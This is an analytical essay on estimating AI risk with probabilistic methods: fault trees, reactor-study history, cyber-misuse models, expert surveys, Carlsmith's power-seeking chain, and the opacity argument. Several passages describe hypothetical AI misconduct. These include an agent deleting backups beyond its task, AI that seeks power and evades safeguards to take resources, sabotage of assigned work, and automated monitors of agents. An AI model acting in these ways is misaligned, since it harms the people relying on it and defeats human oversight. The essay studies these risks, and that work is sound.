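An insurer with no useful record of past claims could copy the engineers who assessed nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Those engineers had seen very few serious accidents, so they estimated the risk from the separate steps that lead to one. Their method, called probabilistic risk assessment, uses diagrams called fault trees and event trees to produce the scenarios, likelihoods and consequences in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. Since 2025, several groups have tried to adapt it to AI.

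### A fault tree and an event tree

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its files, and an employee has to approve every deletion. The company wants to know how often the agent will wrongly delete the customer database. A fault tree starts from that event and works back to its causes. The deletion happens only if the agent requests it and the approval step fails. The approval step fails if the reviewer approves the request by mistake or if somebody has left the step switched off.

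Say the agent makes such a request twice a year, the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of requests, and the approval step is off 1% of the time. Either fault is enough for approval to fail, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.05 + 0.01 − (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.0595, or about 6%. A wrong deletion requires both a request and a failed approval, so the analyst joins those with an AND gate and multiplies 2 by 0.06 to get 0.12 wrong deletions a year, or about one every eight years.

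An event tree traces what can happen after the deletion. Staff notice within an hour 80% of the time and can undo it for $1,000. Otherwise the company has to restore its backup, which works 90% of the time and costs $50,000. If the backup also fails, the company loses the data, which costs it $5 million.

| Path | Times a year | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice within an hour | 0.096 | $1,000 | $96 |
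| Staff notice late, backup works | 0.0216 | $50,000 | $1,080 |
| Staff notice late, backup fails | 0.0024 | $5 million | $12,000 |

The total expected loss is about $13,200 a year, and 91% of it comes from a path that the company should expect about once in 400 years. A better backup is therefore worth paying for, because halving the backup's failure rate would cut the expected loss by 45%, even if nobody learned more about the agent.

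The company can measure most of these numbers. It can slip false requests into the reviewer's queue and practise restoring the backup. But the fault tree stops at the agent, because nobody can diagram the causes of its mistakes. The agent might also do something the tree leaves out, such as deleting the backup as well. If it did that in half of the cases, the expected loss would rise to about $67,000 a year, five times the calculated figure.

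### The reactor study of 1975

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400, applied these trees to two American reactors. A team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen listed the failures that could start an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe. They drew an event tree from each one and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail when needed. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They concluded that, for 100 reactors, an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many, roughly one in a million per year. They thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

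A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study in 1978. The reviewers approved of the trees and wanted regulators to use them more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Their reasons included thin data, weak statistics, and the difficulty of allowing for human error and common-cause failures. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

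The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. It began with a small loss of coolant, which the operators then made worse. Rasmussen's team had already identified both kinds of failure, finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most.

Its total has also held up better than the review might suggest. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with five severe core melts, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That rate, one per 4,000 reactor-years, is at the edge of the range the team gave. The comparison is rough, since most of those reactors differed from the two in the study and a single tsunami caused three of the melts. Even this limited evidence took about half a century to collect.

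### Adapting the method to AI

Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the reactor study, but AI developers lack the component data that Rasmussen's team had. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use a power grid to explain the difference. An analyst can draw the grid's generators, lines and breakers, then combine their known failure rates. A neural network can't be broken down into components in this way. Its behaviour may also change each time developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways that nobody had mapped. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

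In their version, assessors start from properties of the whole system instead of its parts, including its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what its tools and permissions allow, and which areas of life it could affect. They trace routes from these properties to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For each route, they record their evidence and assumptions, then choose a likelihood band and a severity band. A workbook collects the results into a report card.

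The bands can be as wide as a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities would claim too much where there is little or no history. They suggest calculating the likelihood of a misuse scenario like this:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(somebody misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if somebody misuses it)

If an assessor puts the first factor between 10% and 100% and each of the others between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in 100,000 and one in 100. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the middle 90% of the probability spans a factor of about 46 instead of 1,000, assuming all values in a band are equally likely on a logarithmic scale. But an assessor who is too optimistic about one factor is probably too optimistic about the others, so the true uncertainty is likely wider than that.

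Bands this wide can separate a negligible risk from a serious one. They are less helpful to a developer deciding whether a safeguard that halves the risk is worth its cost, because the risk before and after will often fall in the same band.

### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer to express risk as a number with a range around it. They multiply how often somebody starts a chain of events by the chance that the chain runs to its end and by the harm if it does. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this method to cyberattacks, for which there are at least some past losses to start from.

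The kinds of attacker, target and attack can combine in hundreds of ways. Murray and colleagues kept nine scenarios that seemed realistic and in which they expected AI to make a difference. These range from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing secrets, with ransomware, data theft and attacks on power supplies in between. For each scenario, they first estimated the yearly damage without AI, mostly from police, government and industry reports. A cybersecurity expert then checked the figures.

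To connect an AI model's abilities to the damage, the researchers then took two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. They asked experts to estimate each number in the calculation, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts could revise their answers after a group discussion.

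A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. Using one expert at a time keeps the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every factor together, so the simulation doesn't average away the extremes.

This elicitation takes weeks or months of skilled people's time. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted, enough for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts.

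### Ransomware against small firms

The scenario with human experts concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The calculation without AI is short:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Together, the gangs succeed 128 times a year. Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery, and about $165,000 is the ransom, averaged over all victims, including the many who don't pay. Each input rests on further guesses. Murray and colleagues estimated that there were ten gangs by starting with about 700 criminal groups and multiplying by the shares that were the right size, chose this kind of victim and used these methods. They thought the true number could be anywhere from one to 40.

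They checked the result against one published estimate of worldwide ransoms, which was $813 million for 2024. If every criminal in the trade earned as much as the members of these gangs, the total would be about $600 million a year. The comparison supports the ransom figure, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage.

The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely values, so it isn't an average. The ranges extend much further above those values than below them. For example, if there are between one and 40 gangs and the most likely number is ten, the average would be perhaps 15 to 20. The average yearly damage is probably about twice the $102 million.

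The simulated experts' answers show how AI changes the calculation. Murray and colleagues give most likely values for each factor, and multiplying those, with attempts held at 200 per gang, gives:

| | Without AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
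| Damage a year | $102 million | About $240 million | About $470 million |

None of these factors even triples, but together they raise the damage more than fourfold.

The human experts estimated a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases ten or more times as large. They disagreed mainly about quantities, such as the number of gangs. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were as much as 70% lower. In the human results, the average damage was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of it.

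Neither the human experts nor the language model gave reliable estimates. One expert estimated a factor's value with AI at only a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Another expert gave the same answer for a factor at every level of AI. The language model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

### Results across the nine scenarios

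The best AI of autumn 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur email fraud, and decreased it in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the average by cutting off the worst outcomes. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the language model's overconfidence.

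In some scenarios AI increases risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. A developer who measured only how often attacks succeed would miss some of the increase.

Some of the simplifications make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. Having experts estimate average damage could make the estimates too low, because, as Murray and colleagues admit, people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models of late 2026 are also considerably more capable than those in the study.

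Jackson and colleagues also point out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent with little justification. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be linked, and one with ten inputs has 45. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the number of attackers and their success rate unchanged or to triple both. Each factor doubles on average, so an analyst who assumed independence would expect four times the damage, when the true average is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 times.

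All nine scenarios involve misuse, in which the AI does what its user wants. They therefore provide no evidence on whether opaque systems fail more often, and they do not support the third premise of the black-box argument. Murray and colleagues also intend their method to cover loss of control, but note that such scenarios have no baseline without AI. An analyst would have to estimate the whole risk instead of an increase in a known one.

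### Asking experts about catastrophe

A quicker approach is to ask experts for the final figure. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published estimates from 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. For 18 of those risks, the estimated chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%.

How alarming this is depends heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which sets the threshold at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. This implies a value of $100,000 per death. American government agencies value a life saved at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, and at that rate a million deaths would equal a loss of over $10 trillion. Jackson and colleagues report that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is $20 million per death.

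The financial threshold in the expert study is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion and killed fewer than 2,000 people. If a loss of $100 billion from AI were 100 times as likely as a million deaths, a 10% chance of catastrophe would include only about a 0.1% chance of the deaths. Someone who cites the study as evidence of a danger to humanity needs the probability of the deaths alone, which the combined definition doesn't provide.

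The 18 estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another unless the risks overlap. If each catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within five years, the expected number is 1.8, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 85%. Some of the experts may believe that. But a single event, such as a huge cyberattack, could count as several of the catastrophes, and the chance of any catastrophe could then be much closer to 10%.

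The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. There is no register of AI risk experts to sample at random, so a panel consists of the people who are invited and agree to take part. People who study a danger, or who volunteer to answer questions about it, are probably more worried about it than average. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This was about eight times the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record on shorter-term questions. A panel of 272 people reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't correct for an outlook that the members share.

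### A catastrophe estimate from six factors

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the question up instead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically with advanced abilities | 65% |
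| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

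The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Critics object that a long chain like this biases the estimate downward. People hesitate to write 98% or 99%, and six factors of 90% give a product of only 53%. People also find it hard to assume that the earlier claims are true when they estimate the later ones. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, much else has presumably gone wrong, and the chance of losing control may be higher than it looks today. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the probability of any others has to be added.

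The reply is that multiplication is correct if each factor is conditional on the ones before it, and that a claim with many parts *should* be less probable than one with few. People also make the opposite mistake of finding a story more convincing because it is detailed. An author can test for both errors by asking instead what would have to go right. Both sides have a point, but the objection is about how people choose the numbers, and a critic can correct for that by choosing different ones.

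The result is very sensitive to that choice. If the second and sixth factors stay the same, raising the other four by 15 percentage points each gives a product of about 15%, and lowering them by the same amount gives about 1%. Few people could defend a probability for any of these claims to within 15 points, so Carlsmith's estimate is best read as a range from about 1% to 15%, even by someone who broadly shares his views.

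### What developers state about their models

AI developers mostly avoid such calculations. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds and list the safeguards required when a model reaches each threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that a model's capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the score affects several factors, but the damage also depends on how many gangs there are and how well firms protect themselves.

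Developers are most willing to put numbers on severity. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That works out to around $100 million per death, a thousand times the rate in the expert study. But the framework defines its two danger levels in words, without probabilities. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes.

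The same is true when developers describe the risk that remains. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on whether its models might sabotage the work people give them, and it judges the risk to be very low but not negligible. Two readers could both accept that judgment even if one takes "very low" to mean one in a million and the other one in a hundred, a difference of a factor of 10,000. Jackson and colleagues similarly object that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for how much a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, can't be enforced consistently without a measure.

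Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the frameworks more severely. They argue that the broad categories hide large differences in risk, that the reasoning from a capability to a danger is often weak, and that testing can show only the minimum a model can do, because testers may fail to elicit its other abilities. They also object that the frameworks treat building larger models as the default instead of something to justify.

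Developers have a fair reason for their reluctance. They can test whether a model completes a task, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require judgements about criminals, governments and the public that they have no special ability to make. A precise figure could also mislead people more than an honest description in words. But aviation has complete requirements, which specify both a severity (the loss of the aircraft) and a limit on how often it may happen. Ziosi and colleagues note that ordinary risk management sets the criteria for an acceptable risk before anyone analyses the system. A developer whose criterion is as loose as "very low" could in effect decide what is acceptable after seeing the results.

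### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. One is to count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough. Another is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no reason to give it authority just because it is expressed as a number.

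They add that a forecaster's record is little help, because it comes from questions that are settled quickly and often. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, a century without one would do little to show who was right, since even at 1% a year there is a 37% chance of no catastrophe in a century.

One argument for explicit estimates is that they show where people disagree. Two people who put Carlsmith's total at 1% and 15% can compare their six factors and see which ones they need to discuss. They would have less to compare if they had only said "unlikely" and "quite possible". Murray and colleagues also point out that a number can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten and yearly losses don't change, the model needs revising. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly"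 is much harder to refute.

This defence works well for ransomware, where researchers can count new losses every year, but poorly for a catastrophe that would happen once. Even for ransomware, the evidence may get worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that incident records often don't show whether attackers used AI, and that reports of the damage vary widely between sources. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, researchers will also lose the comparison with attacks made without it. They might then have to measure how much AI helps by running experiments in which only some volunteers can use it.

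A developer who releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, even if they refuse to put a number on it, and so has a government that allows the release. They may not need a precise probability, since it can be enough to know that one design is safer than another, or that a limit outside the model caps the damage. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet regardless of the estimate. Opacity makes it hard to prove that the inside of an AI model meets such requirements, but a company can still impose them on the payments the model may make or the files it may delete.

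Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of extinction, but their objection is weaker against the models that produce such estimates. The 1978 review doubted the reactor study's probabilities and still recommended its method. An engineer who distrusted the figure of one in 20,000 could have used the same trees to see that small leaks deserved more attention.

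## Does a higher failure rate imply large total harm?

The black-box argument draws a conclusion about catastrophe from a claim about how often opaque systems fail. In the working formula N × f × h × S, its third premise is that opacity multiplies the failure rate f by some number k greater than one. If nothing else changes, the expected harm rises by the same factor. But Grace and colleagues give no value for k, the number of uses N, the spread to harm h or the average severity S, so the total could be trivial or enormous.

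### The argument in numbers

Suppose an understood system fails once in a million uses, and an opaque one that does the same work fails once in 10,000, so k is 100. People use each system a billion times a year, and 1% of failures cause harm:

| | Understood system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harms a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total if each harm costs $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
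| Total if each harm costs $10 million | $100 million | $10 billion |

The figure for the opaque system is 100 times higher in every row. But an opaque system whose harms cost $1,000 each does only a hundredth as much damage as an understood system whose harms cost $10 million each. We need S to know whether the total is large, and the third premise gives no information about S.

A higher failure rate can also make up for low severity only up to a point, because f can't exceed one. If the opaque system failed every time, it would cause ten million harms a year, which at $1,000 each come to $10 billion, but nobody would keep using it. Even at 100,000 failures a year, or about 274 a day, somebody would probably notice and either fix the system or stop using it. A failure that happens once in a billion uses and kills a million people would come without such warning.

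An estimate of expected harm can easily omit the probability that a failure leads to harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates expected cost with a language model that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time. The paper multiplies this rate by an average liability claim of $500,000 to get $5,000 per consultation. That figure is right only if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If one in 1,000 did, the expected cost would be $5 per consultation.

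A catastrophe is usually a single event, not a yearly total, so its probability needs a separate calculation. Suppose that one harm in 100,000 is catastrophic and that harms occur independently. If opacity raises the number of harms from 10 to 1,000 a year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.01% to about 1%. This assumes that some harms can be catastrophic, and that the extra harms are as likely to be catastrophic as the others. If all 990 extra harms were minor, the chance would stay at 0.01%.

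To argue that the risk of catastrophe is large, someone therefore has to show that at least one kind of failure could cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would sometimes miss that failure, and that people will use the system enough for a small chance per use to matter. The standard objection is right that opacity doesn't establish any of this. But opacity still matters, because if you already have another reason to expect catastrophic failures, a k of 100 is alarming.

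### Whether people give opaque systems power

The fourth premise begins with "if such systems are powerful", and nothing else in the argument shows that they are. Power here includes both what a system can do and what people allow it to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, states in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the possible damage from an agent's failure scales directly with the trust and permissions its user has granted. Similarly, Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?* that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but whether this leads to harmful actions depends on the agent's tools.

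Opacity and power are likely to occur in the same systems, because nobody knows how to build something with the abilities of a modern language model by hand, from parts they understand. The training that gives the model its abilities also leaves its makers unable to explain how it works. A useful model attracts more users, which raises N, and people let it do more on its own, which tends to raise h and S. But the power comes from usefulness, not opacity. A network with random weights is just as opaque, but no company would let it issue refunds, because it could not do the job.

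On the other hand, people often limit what they entrust to things they don't understand. A new drug normally goes to a small group of volunteers first, and reaches the public only after larger trials. If AI developers and their customers were equally careful, N and S would both stay small for opaque systems while their failure rates remained uncertain.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that they are not. Stein tracked 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to read a file or send an email. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, adds that the number of tool packages that can make payments grew from 46 in January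 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. However, Stein measured use by downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools. In addition, most of the tools that change something support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files.

Users also loosen their control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly moved from approving actions in advance to watching for problems. But their experience may feel like stronger evidence of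 safety than it is. By the zero-failure bound, 750 sessions without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.4% per session.

Some of Anthropic's other figures are more reassuring. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, a person seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. That is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and at the same rate a billion actions would include eight million. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are probably harder to notice, than in the simplest (87%). Anthropic's own model produced these ratings, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

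In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several Claude Code plans, instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that 25% of sessions already started with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests without reading them, so the high approval rate may not mean that the requests were safe. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the automated check also lets some harmful actions through. The check is itself a trained model, so one opaque system now supervises another. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

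Overall, people have been giving opaque systems more authority because the systems worked well, not because anyone had explained how they work. People have shown some caution, since most of this authority is over software, where they can usually undo a mistake. But the user of an AI agent can remove its limits by changing a setting, whereas a drug company has to complete its trials before it can sell a drug. This growth in authority is evidence that N and S are rising, but not that S has reached a catastrophic level, because an agent that edits files or makes payments would normally have to do something much more harmful than its assigned task to endanger a large part of humanity.

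### The comparison with human workers

Employers already depend on human workers, who are also opaque. Nobody can trace an employee's decision through their brain, yet companies let employees make payments and governments let them run power stations. If opacity and power were enough for a catastrophe, human workers would probably have caused one by now. Grace and Young mention a related objection to a different argument, which predicts that AI systems with harmful goals will take control of the future. The objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to human groups such as corporations, so the argument's supporters need to explain why those groups are not an existential risk.

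The usual reply is that people differ from one another and act slowly. Stein expects AI agents to act faster than the people they replace, and more alike because they have similar training. In a benefits office where 1,000 clerks each decide 20 claims a day, a clerk who misreads a new rule will get 100 claims wrong if a supervisor finds out after five days. If copies of a single model decide all the claims and misread the rule in the same way, 100,000 will be wrong by then. Speed can make this worse, because the copies might clear a backlog of a million claims in an afternoon, before a supervisor has looked at any of them.

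As with any correlated failure, copying alone makes the worst case worse but doesn't raise the expected number of wrong claims. Stein also accepts that the harms from replacing people on a large scale are still mostly theoretical.

The reply is correct, but the danger it describes comes from copying and speed, which ordinary software also has. Knight Capital's rapid losses came from conventional trading code. If the differences between AI agents and human workers make large harms more likely, opacity is at most a small part of the reason.

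Opacity probably matters more for how well employers can prepare. People have long experience of how other people fail, such as through tiredness or greed, and have arranged work to allow for it. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment because it can't know what either employee is thinking. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that came out last month, and its failures may be unlike those of the person it replaces. The comparison with people is therefore no reason to worry less about opaque systems. Institutions can rely on opaque people partly because they limit what any one person can do.

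### When small harms add up

An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The working formula gives only an average, so it can produce the same result for one such catastrophe as for a large number of small events. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but no number of ordinary crashes would end humanity, because the survivors recover and have children. Harms from AI could likewise be terrible in total without threatening humanity's survival.

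Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and also describes an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken a society's ability to cope until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

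Suppose that harms from AI reduce a society's ability to cope by one percentage point each year, and that people repair 20% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at about 5 points, because yearly repairs then equal the new harm. If people repair only 2% a year, the damage rises towards 50 points. It would also rise towards 50 points if repairs stayed at 20% but there were ten times as many harms. In practice the two could happen together, because one kind of damage can slow the repair of another. For example, people who no longer trust the news or their government are harder to organise after a disaster.

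Kasirzadeh describes how this might happen by 2035. In this scenario, AI-made propaganda and mass surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust, criminals use AI to break into household devices, and automated trading has made markets unstable. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

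Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without anything like human extinction, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that disruption can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is not evidence that they would fail to recover. Another weakness is that the attack in her scenario would be a huge disaster even in a healthy society, so small harms do not account for all the damage. She thinks there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less likely than the decisive one, and proposes studying it with computer simulations. Without such work, nobody knows how close a society is to collapse or how quickly it repairs itself.

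The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades banks reduced the cash they held in reserve, and this caused little alarm because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. The system had become fragile, but no series of failures pushed regulators to act in time. A quiet record may therefore be poor evidence of safety. Vredenburgh adds that each new AI system contributes very little to the total risk, so a regulator who judges them one at a time may approve every one. She suggests stress tests like those that central banks run, which simulate a shock and check whether the system survives it. (The financial crisis of 2008 was not existential either, so the comparison supports the idea of hidden fragility more than the idea of permanent collapse.)

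The accumulative view supports the black-box argument better than the decisive view does. On the decisive view, a failure has to be catastrophic by itself, so a higher rate of minor failures makes no difference. If harms accumulate, the total depends on how fast they occur compared with how fast people repair the damage, so a higher failure rate could be dangerous even when no single failure is severe. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, most of the harm comes from people who deliberately use AI to deceive, spy or attack, and opacity would not make those uses more common.

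### Arguments that give a reason for large harm

Some other arguments about AI explain why the harm would be so large. The best known, which Vold and Harris (2021) set out in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, concerns systems with the wrong goals. On this argument, it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people may not be able to control it. Its goals might conflict with human values, since intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the system would be likely to take resources that people need.

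A system like this would try to get around safeguards that stood in its way, which puts h close to one, and would take as many resources as it could use, which makes S very large. The black-box argument leaves both factors open.

Vold and Harris conclude only that building such a system is possible, which describes a hazard but not yet a risk. They say the probability is very low and depends on assumptions about the system's motivations and its power to change the world. However, a narrower system that isn't superintelligent might be enough if it could act directly in a critical area, such as military decisions.

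Opacity contributes mainly to the step about losing control. Vold and Harris give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with some moves that its own engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. If even experts can't predict what a system will do, it may do serious damage before anyone can intervene. Opacity also makes it harder to find bad goals before release, because developers have to infer a model's goals from tests that it might pass even if those goals are bad. But AlphaGo also illustrates the standard objection. It was opaque and better than any human at its task, but it could do no harm because it could only choose moves in a board game.

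Misaligned goals can be dangerous even without opacity. Vold and Harris repeat an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The mistake is in the instruction, which left out something people care about. Even so, somebody who understood the machine's plan might have stopped it in time.

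Grace and Young's list includes several more arguments that involve large harm. In this table, the last column is a judgement about each argument, not something they state:

| Argument | Why the harm would be large | What opacity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | The system gains the power to achieve its goals | Developers are less able to detect bad goals or predict what the system will do |
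| Loss of control through inferiority | People hand most decisions to more competent systems | People can't properly check the decisions they hand over |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Developers can't be sure that a model will refuse to help |
| Large impacts | AI changes society on a very large scale | The changes are harder to foresee |

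The last of these is the weakest, because it assumes the scale instead of explaining it. Grace and Young note that electricity production also has a very large impact on society, but nobody considers electricity producers an existential risk for that reason. The catastrophic tools argument explains the scale most clearly, since a weapon can kill millions whether or not anyone understands the AI that helped design it.

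Grace and Young also warn that the arguments on their list often describe the same scenarios in different terms, so an analyst can't simply add up their probabilities. Opacity makes the probabilities even harder to combine because it could raise several of them at once, and better interpretability could lower them together.
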